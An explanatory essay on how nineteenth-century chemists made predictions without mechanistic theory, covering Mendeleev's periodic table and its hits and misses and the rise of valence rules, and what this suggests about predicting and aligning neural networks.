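# Chemical classification and catalyst screening before mechanistic theory, and whether neural networks can be predicted the same way

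## What it means to predict without knowing the mechanism

Nineteenth-century chemists predicted undiscovered elements and worked out how many compounds of a given composition could exist, before anyone knew what was inside an atom. Early in the twentieth century, industrial chemists tested thousands of candidates to find a catalyst that combines nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia at a useful speed. An explanation of how it works came decades later. In each case, chemists could tell what would happen often enough to build on it, without knowing the mechanism.

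Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, seem to be in a similar position. They can measure what these programs do and partly catalogue what they have learned, but they have no general theory that explains either. Whether they can expect the same success as the chemists depends on what kind of knowledge the chemists had.

### Classification, screening and mechanistic theory

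A classification is an arrangement of known items by shared or graded properties, made without knowing what causes the pattern. Luke Howard, a London manufacturing chemist, sorted clouds by shape in 1802 and gave them Latin names such as cirrus and cumulus. Somebody who has learned the scheme can watch thin cirrus thicken into a grey sheet and expect rain within a day or so. Howard had no theory of weather fronts, and the forecast doesn't need one, because clouds of one kind have tended to come with the same weather. Generally, a few visible properties place a new item in a class, and its other properties then probably resemble those of its neighbours. Gavranović (2024), in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, points out that people classified animals and plants for thousands of years before the discovery of evolution changed how they understood the groups.

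Empirical screening means testing many candidates against a measured goal and keeping the best, with little theory to guide the choice. A gardener plants twenty varieties of tomato in one bed, weighs the crop from each, and next spring sows only the variety with the heaviest crop. She can be fairly confident that it will do well again in that bed, though perhaps a little less well, since the winner of a single season probably had some luck. But she has learned almost nothing about a twenty-first variety, and little about how the winner would do in a neighbour's clay, because she didn't find out which property of the plant made the difference.

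A mechanistic theory derives a system's behaviour from its parts and how they interact. Philosophers have defined mechanisms in many ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely accepted definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The greenhouse effect is an example. Visible and ultraviolet sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground. The ground gives off infrared radiation, which carbon dioxide and methane absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. It follows that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, even at concentrations that nobody has ever measured.

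Neither the cloud names nor the tomato trial could support such a prediction about a change nobody has yet made. The philosopher James Woodward requires that a model of a mechanism let us see how the overall output would change if someone altered a component.

Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee good forecasts. A physicist understands how a die tumbles but still cannot predict the number it will land on. The three kinds of knowledge also mix in practice, since a chemist who screens materials usually uses some classification to choose which ones to try first. It is useful to ask where the support for any particular prediction came from.

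### Near cases and far ones

Howard sorted clouds by shape, so his scheme has no scale on which a missing cloud type could leave a gap. Other classifications have an ordering variable, a measured quantity by which people arrange the items. Dmitri Mendeleev's 1869 periodic table used atomic weight, and a family that marks a child's height on a door frame uses age.

Suppose a family marked a child's height on a door frame at age six (115 cm) and age eight (127 cm), but forgot to at seven. A guess of 121 cm for the missing height will be close. This is interpolation, predicting a case that lies between known cases. Extrapolation is predicting a case outside their range. The same two marks imply growth of 6 cm a year, and at that rate the child will be 259 cm tall at thirty. The marks don't show that growth will stop, but a doctor who knows that the growing zones in the bones close by the end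 of adolescence can rule out that height without having met the child.

Interpolation can also go wrong when behavior changes abruptly between known cases, as when water freezes between 20 °C and −20 °C. How close a new case is to known ones also depends on the variable used to compare them. A seven-year-old with a hormone deficiency is between six and eight by age, but has a hormone level well outside the range of the children on the chart.

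### Facts already known and facts not yet known

Accommodation is fitting a scheme to facts already known, rather than predicting facts not yet known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over this difference to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the 1840s. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not much impress scientists.

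A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why Whewell's view is appealing. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. The two lists are identical, but almost anyone would have more confidence in the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss. The first person needed no method to copy down 99 results, but the chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. The second person therefore very probably has a reliable method, which will probably work once more.

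John Maynard Keynes thought that a hypothesis gains no special support from having predicted the evidence. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has independent grounds for it, and that those grounds are what make it credible. This is compatible with the coin case if a successful prediction counts as a sign of a good method. Evidence can also support a hypothesis that was built to fit it, as a counterexample from Colin Howson shows. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30 per cent are black, and concludes that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this conclusion very well, even though it was drawn directly from them. But in this case there was already a trusted model of the draw, and the only thing left to estimate was the proportion of black tickets.

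The maker of a classification can choose which properties count, where one group ends, and which awkward measurements to distrust. The more of these choices he has made, the less a good fit to old facts proves. According to *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, philosophers now mostly ask whether the maker of a theory took the evidence into account when constructing it, and care less about when the evidence was found. A fact known for years can therefore still count as a prediction if the theory's maker didn't take it into account.

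### Neural networks, features and capabilities

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results, and passes on a number computed from the sum. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The developers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", in the words of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and they end up with a web of billions of weights that nobody can easily decipher. A trained network is usually called a model.

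A network learns to detect patterns that nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image networks, whose first layers might detect edges while deeper layers combine these into faces. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. The activations are the numbers that its units output for a given input, and a direction is a fixed proportion among them. The property "this sentence is in French" might appear as one unit's activation rising by two for every one that another's falls, with hundreds of other activations changing in proportion and no single unit representing French.

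A capability is a kind of task that a model can do, measured by its success on test items. Anyone who can query a model can measure a capability, whereas finding a feature requires examining the network's internals. Measuring a capability well is harder, because a high score on questions that were in the training data is accommodation rather than prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem as data contamination, and adds that even uncontaminated benchmark results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

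### Every weight readable, and still no theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress how little about a network is out of reach. Researchers can record every weight and every activation. They also know the rule of training exactly, and in its basic form it fits on one line:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

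Here θ is the list of weights, L is the error on the training examples, ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Yet no unified framework explains why or how the trained network performs as it does. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity. An enormous number of weights interact nonlinearly, and no one has yet found a simple description of the training data.

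A network's weights determine its output for any given input, but finding that output means running the network and observing the result. This gives no answer about inputs nobody has tried or networks nobody has trained, so the weights alone are not a mechanistic theory. A complete list of the molecules in the atmosphere would likewise fall short as a theory of the greenhouse effect, because it leaves out which facts about the molecules matter and how they combine. According to Gavranović, researchers understand the individual operations completely but lack a good account of the building blocks at the intermediate scale, between those operations and the behaviour of the whole.

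They can sometimes close it for very small behaviours. OpenAI trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. The researchers found that a handful of these connections let a model end a string of text in the programming language Python with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. An early layer detects the opening mark and identifies its kind, and a later step copies that kind to the end of the string. This small circuit still works when the researchers remove everything else, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit. For this one behaviour, that meets Woodward's requirement. Large parts of even these models remain unexplained, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones.

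Here, "no mechanistic theory" means no general one. Simon and colleagues believe that such a theory is on its way, and they can point to pieces of it, including exact solutions for simplified networks. They expect it to describe mostly coarse statistics of learning, such as how the average error falls as a network grows. They concede that such a theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

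### Why the order matters for AI risk

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Developers test a model before releasing it, but it then receives requests and runs in settings that they did not test. The claim that a model is aligned is therefore a prediction, and often an extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways.

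If useful prediction can come before theory, alignment may be an engineering problem. Developers would measure, catalogue, test and correct, and theory would come later, as thermodynamics did after the steam engine. Some interpretability researchers cite Mendeleev as a precedent for this approach. If theory has to come first, developers may need a theoretical advance before anyone can trust the most capable systems, and the common criticism that machine learning is alchemy becomes a practical concern.

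The answer could easily differ from one purpose to another. A method that is right 95 times in 100 is excellent for forecasting test scores and hopeless for ruling out a rare and disastrous action. A general verdict on whether chemists "managed without theory" would therefore settle little, and three narrower questions do more work in each case, chemical or computational:

1. What did people predict before anyone observed it? This separates forecasts from schemes that their makers adjusted until they fitted.
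2. How far did the prediction lie from known cases? Filling a gap between two neighbours is weak evidence that the same method will work beyond the edge of the table.
3. What did a wrong prediction cost? Screening depends on failures, sometimes thousands of them. The gardener can afford nineteen poor varieties because each one costs her a few square feet of soil, and she would need a different method if one bad variety could poison the whole garden.

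## Mendeleev's periodic table and the elements it predicted

In March 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev presented an arrangement of the roughly 62 known elements in order of atomic weight. He left some places empty and claimed that undiscovered elements belonged there. Over the next seventeen years other chemists found gallium, scandium and germanium, which had many of the properties he had described. He also predicted several elements that don't exist, and he didn't anticipate the noble gases.

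### Weights and oxides

The atomic weight of an element is the mass of one of its atoms on a scale where hydrogen is about 1. Chemists in Mendeleev's day couldn't weigh single atoms, so they calculated atomic weights from the proportions in which elements combine. In water, 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, oxygen has an atomic weight of 8, but if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the weight is 16. Chemists disagreed about such formulas, so they also disagreed about atomic weights.

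They held an international congress at Karlsruhe in 1860 to settle the matter. Mendeleev, in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, a lecture he gave in London in 1889, recalled that the delegates failed to agree, but that within a few years the weights defended there by the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro had won out. Mendeleev thought that nobody could have found the periodic pattern without them, and gave six metals as an example:

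| | | |
|---|---|---|
| potassium 39 | rubidium 85 | caesium 133 |
| calcium 40 | strontium 87 | barium 137 |

Each metal in the lower row is slightly heavier than the one above it. This pattern disappears with the older system's weights of 20 for calcium, 43.5 for strontium and 68.5 for barium.

Mendeleev also knew the formulas of the elements' oxides, and paid most attention to each element's highest oxide, the one with the most oxygen per atom of the element. Silver, cadmium, indium, tin, antimony, tellurium and iodine are consecutive in his table. Written with two atoms of the element in each formula, their highest oxides are Ag₂O, Cd₂O₂, In₂O₃, Sn₂O₄, Sb₂O₅, Te₂O₆ and I₂O₇. The number of oxygen atoms rises from one to seven, and the next cycle starts at one with caesium. Density falls along the series, from 10.5 for silver to 4.9 for iodine. Mendeleev called this recurrence of properties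 the periodic law, and put elements from the same point in the cycle into one group.

Mendeleev could not explain why chemical properties recurred as atomic weight increased. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, argue that he could not even have stated the periodic law precisely, since he never wrote down the function supposed to connect properties with weights. He drew about 65 different tables during his career. His classification ordered the elements by atomic weight but had no mechanistic theory behind it.

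Even so, Mendeleev trusted the table enough to overrule accepted atomic weights. In his 1871 article, he used indium as an example. Since 38 grams of indium combine with 8 grams of oxygen, its atomic weight could be 38, 76, 114, 152 or 190, depending on the formula of the oxide. At 38, it would need the place potassium already held. At 76, it would belong in a group with no free place between zinc (65) and strontium (87). At 114, it would fit the open place between cadmium (112) and tin (118), where an element should have a weakly basic oxide, as indium does. He ruled out the higher values in the same way and settled on 114, close to the modern value of 114.8.

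He also doubled the atomic weight of uranium from 120 to 240 and cut that of beryllium from 14 to 9.4. Other chemists could check such corrections without using the table. For example, the Swedish chemists Lars Nilson and Otto Pettersson prepared beryllium chloride as a gas, calculated beryllium's atomic weight from it by standard methods, and got a result that agreed with Mendeleev's value.

### Filling a gap by averaging

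Mendeleev's rule was that the properties of an element follow from those of four others: its two neighbours in the same row, and the next lighter and next heavier members of its group. The part of the table where this worked best looked roughly like this (other rows, which hold less similar elements, came in between):

| Group II | Group III | Group IV | Group V |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnesium 24 | aluminium 27 | silicon 28 | phosphorus 31 |
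| zinc 65 | ? | ? | arsenic 75 |
| cadmium 112 | indium 113 | tin 118 | antimony 120 |

He named the missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, after the Sanskrit word for "one". The nearest known elements to eka-silicon are silicon, tin, zinc and arsenic, and the average of their weights is

$$\frac{28 + 118 + 65 + 75}{4} = 71.5$$

Mendeleev predicted an atomic weight of 72 for eka-silicon, now called germanium, whose actual weight is 72.6. The elements in the same row give almost the same answer by themselves. Two elements, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, were missing between zinc at 65 and arsenic at 75. Spacing them evenly gives weights of 68.3 and 71.7, close to Mendeleev's figures of 68 and 72.

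Mendeleev calculated eka-silicon's density from its atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Silicon has an atomic volume of 11 and tin has one of 16, so he estimated 13 for eka-silicon. Dividing its predicted atomic weight of 72 by 13 gives a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 5.3 for germanium.

In his textbook, Mendeleev tested the rule on selenium, whose atomic weight was already known. The weights of its neighbours, sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), average 78.6, close to the measured 79. But he did not always follow the rule. Scerri and Worrall applied it to gallium and got 70.9, two or three units above the values he published, and he never explained the adjustment. He evidently relied partly on chemical judgement that he did not write down, which makes it harder to credit his success to the table alone.

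Eka-boron, the third element he described in detail, was harder to predict. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that the lighter member of the group, boron, belonged to a row that Mendeleev called "typical" and thought an unreliable guide to this part of the table, and that chemists knew too little about the heavier members. He therefore used the neighbours on either side and predicted an atomic weight of 44, halfway between calcium at 40 and titanium at 48. He treated the compounds in the same way. Calcium chloride has a molecular volume of 49 and titanium chloride one of 109, so he predicted 78 for eka-boron chloride, close to the midpoint.

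### Gallium, scandium and germanium

Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in France in 1875 from its spectrum, the pattern of coloured lines in the light that an element emits. He did not know of Mendeleev's prediction. When Mendeleev wrote to the *Comptes Rendus*, the journal of the French Academy of Sciences, that gallium was eka-aluminium, Lecoq suspected him of trying to claim the discovery and said at first that the new metal had significantly different properties.

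Lecoq had measured gallium's density as 4.7, while Mendeleev expected about 5.9. A more accurate measurement, published in 1876, agreed with Mendeleev, who had never seen the metal. Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that Lecoq gave way to Mendeleev's growing reputation, because he went on insisting that Mendeleev's work had played no part in the discovery and would, if anything, have hindered it.

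Nilson found scandium in 1879, and his colleague Per Cleve recognised it as eka-boron. The German chemist Clemens Winkler found germanium in 1886. The table below compares some of Mendeleev's predictions with the values chemists now accept.

| Element | Property | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (eka-aluminium) | Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| | Density, g/cm³ | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
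| | Atomic volume | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| | Melting point | between indium (about 155 °C) and aluminium (660 °C) | 30 °C |
| Scandium (eka-boron) | Atomic weight | about 44 | 45.0 |
| | Formula of oxide | Eb₂O₃ | Sc₂O₃ |
| | Reaction with hydrogen sulphide | forms a precipitate | does not |
| | Sulphate | less soluble than aluminium sulphate | not less soluble |
| Germanium (eka-silicon) | Atomic weight | about 72 | 72.6 |
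| | Density, g/cm³ | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| | Atomic volume | 13 | 13.6 |
| | Melting | only at very high temperature | about 940 °C |

The weights, densities and volumes are all within 5 per cent of the predicted values. Popular accounts that say gallium matched the prediction "to the last property" leave out the melting point, which is so low that the metal melts in the hand. In 1879 Mendeleev offered the explanation that the lightest element is the hardest to melt in some groups and the heaviest is in others. In a group between these, he argued, one "must expect" the middle element to melt most easily. He had never used this argument before gallium's melting point was known, and it contradicts his usual method of averaging. Averaging works only for properties that change smoothly from one neighbour to the next, and the table did not show which properties those were.

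### The full score

Mendeleev gave full descriptions of only these three elements. He mentioned others in passing, usually with a name and a weight and no reasoning.

| Prediction | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eka-manganese | 100 | technetium |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | rhenium, 186 |
| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | polonium, 209 |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | francium, 223 |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | protactinium, 231 |
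| Eka-molybdenum | 140 | no such element |
| Eka-niobium | 146 | no such element |
| Eka-cadmium | 155 | no such element |
| Eka-iodine | 170 | no such element |
| Eka-caesium | 175 | no such element |
| Coronium | 0.4 | no such element |
| Ether ("newtonium") | 0.17 | no such element |

The five predictions from eka-molybdenum to eka-caesium failed because Mendeleev made the cycle containing the lanthanides too short. The lanthanides, which come between barium and tantalum, are metals so alike that chemists took decades to separate them. Their cycle has 32 places, compared with 18 in the earlier long cycles, counting the noble gases. Mendeleev kept to the old length, and so ended up with a row that was almost entirely empty. He remarked in 1871 that this "can hardly be an accident", but he still named elements to go in it. Elements do exist at about those weights, such as promethium at 145,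 but they resemble lanthanum, not niobium or caesium.

These predictions were interpolations by atomic weight, since cerium (140) and tantalum (182) were both known. They failed because the pattern changed within that gap, and chemists could not have seen this from the known elements on either side. Stewart suspects that chemists may be making a similar mistake with the heaviest elements, whose properties they infer largely from their groups. Flerovium (element 114) is below lead in the table, yet experiments suggest that it behaves like a noble gas. Seifert argues in *Prediction and discovery in the search for chemical elements* that beyond element 118 the table no longer has the predictive power it is praised for.

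Mendeleev's predictions of coronium and the ether were reckless extrapolations. Nineteenth-century physicists thought a medium called the ether carried light through empty space, and Mendeleev decided it must be a very light, inert gas. In 1904 he took the ratios of the atomic weights of successive noble gases, xenon to krypton (1.56), krypton to argon (2.15) and argon to helium (9.5), and continued the series to 23.6. He then divided helium's weight of 4 by 23.6 to get 0.17 for the ether. By similar reasoning he gave 0.4 to coronium, the supposed source of a green line in the light of the sun's corona. The line actually comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons. He worked as hard on these two predictions as he had on gallium, and declared it "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen exist.

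Of Mendeleev's 15 predictions, three detailed and twelve in the table, eight succeeded. Stewart quotes the historian and philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri, who calls a success rate of about half "clearly not outstanding". Stewart himself counts eight successes and one error. He treats the five lanthanide failures as one mistake and excludes coronium and the ether because Mendeleev did not connect them with the properties of any known element.

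Published totals differ as well. Stewart counts eleven minor predictions besides the famous three in his abstract, but his text lists ten, plus coronium and the ether. In a comment on *Dmitri Mendeleev's lost elements*, a 2014 Oxford University Press blog post, Scerri put the total at 18 elements predicted and nine discovered, without listing them. The total depends largely on what counts as a prediction. Mendeleev's 1904 table has six further blanks between hydrogen and helium, and including them gives eight successes out of 21. His first table, in *On the Relationship of the Properties of the Elements* (1869), has a question mark at atomic weight 180, in line with titanium and zirconium. Hafnium, discovered in 1923, belongs in that place and has an atomic weight of 178.5. But by 1871 Mendeleev had put lanthanum there, so he had withdrawn a correct prediction. Protactinium could also be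 removed from the successes, since chemists no longer place it in tantalum's group.

Stewart's way of counting is better for finding where the method went wrong. It would not have helped a chemist in 1871 decide whether to risk a year looking for eka-caesium, because he could not have known that the five failures had one cause. He could have noticed, though, that gallium, scandium and germanium were in well-explored parts of the table and eka-caesium was not.

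Mendeleev did not always know which gap a new element filled. When Winkler announced germanium, some chemists thought it was a missing relative of antimony. Mendeleev suggested it was eka-cadmium, a predicted element that doesn't exist. Victor von Richter and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had devised a very similar table, identified it as eka-silicon.

### Argon, for which there was no gap

The modern table has a column of noble gases between the halogens, such as chlorine, and the alkali metals, such as potassium. Mendeleev left no space for this column. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay isolated the first of these gases, argon, in 1894 from ordinary air, which is about 1 per cent argon.

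Argon's molecules weigh about 40. Most known gases have two atoms to a molecule, which would make the atomic weight 20, while a single atom would make it 40, and neither figure had a vacant place. Rayleigh and Ramsay decided between them by measuring the speed of sound in the gas. From this they obtained γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume, which came to 1.66. A formula due to the physicist Rudolf Clausius then gives the share of the molecules' energy that goes into moving from place to place:

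$$\frac{3}{2}(\gamma - 1) = \frac{3}{2} \times 0.66 = 0.99$$

A molecule of two atoms should have energy in rotation as well as in its movement from place to place. Argon had almost no rotational energy, so its molecules were probably single atoms with a weight of 40. Ordering the elements by atomic weight would then put argon after potassium, at 39, where it did not fit the table.

At a Royal Society meeting in January 1895, the physicist Arthur Rücker was prepared to abandon the periodic table if necessary, calling it "an empirical law which is based at present on no dynamical foundation". Mendeleev proposed that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule and a molecular weight of 42, rather than a new element. Rayleigh and Ramsay suggested that it might be a mixture of 93.3 per cent of an element with an atomic weight of 37 and 6.7 per cent of one with an atomic weight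 of 82. Both ideas had little in their favour except that they preserved the table, and neither was widely accepted.

The solution was a new column, which Ramsay proposed to Mendeleev in Berlin in 1900. Scerri and Worrall point out that it could have failed, which makes it more than an adjustment to fit the facts. No one then knew how to make compounds of the new gases, so they plainly belonged together, and each had to fit by weight between a halogen and an alkali metal without disturbing the rest of the table. Krypton and xenon fit, but argon, at 40, was slightly too heavy to come before potassium, and Mendeleev printed its weight as 38. Ramsay had also noticed in 1897 that an inert gas of weight 20 would make the pattern more complete. The following year, he and Morris Travers found neon, which has that weight.

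Mendeleev called the result a "glorious confirmation" of the periodic law. He had failed to predict the noble gases, an entire family of elements that includes argon, which is present in air. But the whole family fit into his table without disrupting the existing arrangement, which probably would not have been possible with a merely convenient list.

### What persuaded other chemists

In the usual account, chemists paid little attention to the table until the missing elements were found. Patrick Maher, the philosopher who devised the thought experiment about predicted coin tosses, uses this account as evidence that successful predictions count for more than facts a theory was built to fit. Peter Lipton, another philosopher, wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions." Both treat the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882 after gallium and scandium were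 discovered, as proof that chemists had changed their attitude.

Scerri and Worrall found that the citation for Mendeleev's Davy Medal doesn't mention the new elements. It praises the "marvellous regularity" with which the properties of seven known elements, lithium to fluorine, recur in the next seven. Mendeleev shared the medal with Meyer, who had drawn no attention to gaps and predicted nothing. Other chemists had made predictions without becoming famous for them. William Odling left spaces in 1864 that gallium and germanium would later fill, and John Newlands predicted an element of atomic weight 73. *Elements and Atoms* records that Newlands received a Davy Medal only in 1887.

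The historian Stephen Brush read chemistry journals and textbooks from 1871 to 1890 and concluded that interest in the table rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. Scerri and Worrall re-examined his figures. Of 197 journal articles that mention the periodic law, 132 do not mention the predicted elements. Of 244 textbooks, 76 mention the law, and 43 of those mention the successful predictions. Scerri and Worrall take the omissions as evidence against Brush. This evidence is weak because a textbook author may leave out his reasons for believing something, and 43 out of 76 is still a majority.

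In any case, Brush's own conclusion was moderate. He ranked the reasons that chemists had for accepting the law, and put its fit with the known elements first, the corrected atomic weights second and the new elements third. He did think that a predicted element counted for more than a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much!" (Mendeleev had 62 known elements, and two successful predictions by 1882.)

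Maher's best argument is about eka-silicon, the third predicted element. In 1871 the case for it rested on 62 known elements, and after gallium and scandium were discovered it rested on 64. Maher says two more elements of the same sort should hardly have mattered, yet chemists went from doubting that eka-silicon existed to expecting it. He concludes that they must have given gallium and scandium extra weight because they had been predicted.

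If their confidence did rise like this, it would have been reasonable. Suppose a chemist in 1871 thinks Mendeleev's method of filling gaps is equally likely to be good, and right nine times in ten, or bad, and right one time in ten. He then gives the eka-silicon prediction a 50 per cent chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the discovery of gallium raises that to 82 per cent, and the discovery of scandium raises it to 89 per cent. A known element that Mendeleev had used to draw up the table would have changed the estimate much less, because he could have fitted it into the table even with a bad method.

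But there is little sign that chemists' confidence changed, and Maher cites no evidence of it apart from the medal. In 1877, two years after gallium's discovery, the English chemist William Crookes wrote that chemists must await eka-silicon "with anxious interest" because of the light it would throw on the theory. He evidently didn't regard the matter as settled, though scandium had not yet been discovered. The confusion over germanium in 1886 also suggests that chemists weren't waiting for eka-silicon, although they may have been sure that it existed and still have been slow to recognise it.

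Scerri and Worrall add that such confidence would have been misplaced, given how many of Mendeleev's other predictions failed. This goes too far, because a chemist could sensibly have trusted the prediction about eka-silicon, which was next to gallium in the table and had known elements above, below and to one side, and not the one about eka-caesium. Scerri and Worrall acknowledge in a footnote that interpolation may deserve more trust than extrapolation.

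Like most philosophers now, they think a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theory's maker used it, not on when it was discovered. Lecoq found gallium without Mendeleev's help and might as easily have found it in 1868. They call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that it would then have supported the table much less. But Mendeleev would then have known about gallium in 1869, when he was deciding where each row should begin, and it would have been hard for anyone else to tell whether he had used it. Because Lecoq found it in 1875, people could be sure he had not. That assurance had some value, since Mendeleev drew 65 tables and explained away a melting point after the event.

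The philosopher Samuel Schindler made a related reply to Scerri and Worrall in 2014. He agrees that timing does not matter in itself, but regards a successful new prediction as a symptom of a real connection between facts, which does matter. The periodic table is based on the assumption that many separate facts about the elements are connected. When all the facts are known beforehand, it is hard to judge whether they are connected or the author has merely arranged them neatly. The discovery of a new element with the expected weight, oxide and density together is a sign that they are.

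The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence that Scerri and Worrall prefer also contains predictions. When Mendeleev changed beryllium's accepted atomic weight, he was predicting what a better measurement would show, and Nilson and Pettersson could have proved him wrong. The new column for argon led Ramsay to discover neon. In both cases the result could have counted against the table, which was not true when Mendeleev explained gallium's melting point.

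### Atomic numbers

Mendeleev ordered the elements by atomic weight, which was slightly the wrong variable. Iodine belongs with chlorine and bromine, so it has to come after tellurium, but tellurium is the heavier of the two. Mendeleev blamed the measurement and insisted in 1869 that tellurium's weight must lie between 123 and 126, though it is 127.6. He later suggested that a heavier, undiscovered, similar element had contaminated the samples. He had been right to reject the accepted weights of indium and beryllium because they didn't fit the table, but he was mistaken about tellurium.

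Mendeleev also could not use atomic weights to count the missing elements. In his 1904 table, the steps from potassium through calcium, scandium, titanium, vanadium and chromium to manganese are 1.0, 4.0, 4.0, 3.3, 0.7 and 2.9. With steps this uneven, there might or might not be another element within a step of 4.0. The French chemist Adolphe Wurtz had pointed out in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same weight, so if cobalt had been unknown, nobody would have found it by looking for a gap.

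In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that different elements give off under bombardment by electrons. The frequency ν of the strongest line follows a simple formula,

$$\nu = \tfrac{3}{4}\,cR\,(Z-1)^2$$

where c is the speed of light, R is a constant already known from the spectrum of hydrogen, and Z is a whole number that rises by one from each element to the next. Physicists later identified this atomic number as the number of protons in the nucleus. Cobalt is 27 and nickel 28, argon is 18 and potassium 19, and tellurium is 52 and iodine 53. Atomic weight depends on neutrons as well as protons, and tellurium atoms have more neutrons on average than iodine atoms do. Mendeleev had put the two in the right order by trusting their chemistry, and there was nothing wrong with the weight of tellurium.

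Because atomic numbers are whole numbers, chemists could also tell exactly how many elements were missing between hydrogen (1) and uranium (92). Seven numbers still had no established element: 43, 61, 72, 75, 85, 87 and 91. In 1925 Walter Noddack and Ida Tacke isolated rhenium, number 75, which Seifert notes was the last element discovered by isolating it from nature. In 1937 Emilio Segrè found technetium, number 43, in molybdenum exposed to high-energy radiation. By 1945 all seven places were full. Mendeleev's ether had no possible place in the table, because there is no whole number of protons between zero and one.

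## Valence rules and the counting of possible compounds

When Mendeleev was making his predictions, organic chemists were already using valence, the number of bonds that an atom of a given element forms, to predict how many different compounds could have the same composition. Hydrogen has a valence of one, oxygen two, nitrogen usually three and carbon four. For other elements, the group in the periodic table is a rough guide. Mendeleev's prediction of an atomic weight could be off by a unit or two and still count as a success, but these counts had to be exact. If chemists predicted three compounds and found four, there was an error in either the prediction or the observation.

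### A fixed number of bonds

The idea of valence came from work on metals. In *On a New Series of Organic Bodies Containing Metals* (1852), the English chemist Edward Frankland described how tin combines with ethyl, a group of two carbon and five hydrogen atoms. Tin alone readily takes up a second portion of oxygen after the first, but tin that already carries an ethyl group takes up only one, even in boiling dilute nitric acid, as though the ethyl group had taken the place of the other portion.

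Frankland observed that nitrogen, phosphorus, arsenic and antimony each combine with either three or five atoms of other elements. Nitrogen, for example, combines with three hydrogen atoms in ammonia (NH₃). He inferred that an element's "combining-power" is always satisfied by the same number of atoms, whatever those atoms are, "without offering any hypothesis regarding the cause". His own examples did not fit this rule neatly, since each element could take either three or five atoms.

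Frankland had also drawn up a table of 28 compounds, with four elements down the side and hydrogen and six organic groups along the top. Chemists knew seven of the 28. He expected that they could make most of the others, and by 1852 Löwig and Schweitzer had made the compound of antimony and ethyl.

In 1858, the German August Kekulé and the Scot Archibald Couper independently worked out what this meant for carbon, as Rocke recounts in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015). In *On a New Chemical Theory*, Couper gave carbon a combining limit of four and argued that carbon atoms also bond to one another. His evidence was that chemists could replace the hydrogen in a carbon compound with chlorine, one atom at a time, and the carbon atoms stayed together, so hydrogen couldn't be what joined them.

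Couper also thought that carbon uses its bonds two at a time, and concluded that it "must ever remain impossible" to isolate a group such as CH₃ or C₂H₅. One of the carbon atoms in such a group has an unused bond, so two of the groups will join. Frankland's 1852 paper mentions a gas that he took to be free ethyl, but it was butane, C₄H₁₀, which is two ethyl groups joined.

Many chemists who used these rules doubted that atoms were real. Kekulé wrote in 1867 that he did "not believe in the actual existence of atoms" as indivisible particles, although as a chemist he found the assumption of atoms "absolutely necessary". He expected someone to eventually find a mathematical and mechanical explanation for what chemists called atoms. Görs (1997), in *Chemie und Atomismus im deutschsprachigen Raum (1860-1910)*, quotes this passage and argues that German-speaking chemists generally asked whether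 they could work with atoms rather than whether atoms existed.

Chemists also disagreed about what a bond was. Wilhelm Lossen argued in 1880 that an atom's valence is the number of other atoms in its binding zone. Since one atom can't be in the same zone twice, he rejected double bonds. Merz (1906), a historian of European thought, wrote that many eminent chemists still refused to see any real meaning in structural formulas.

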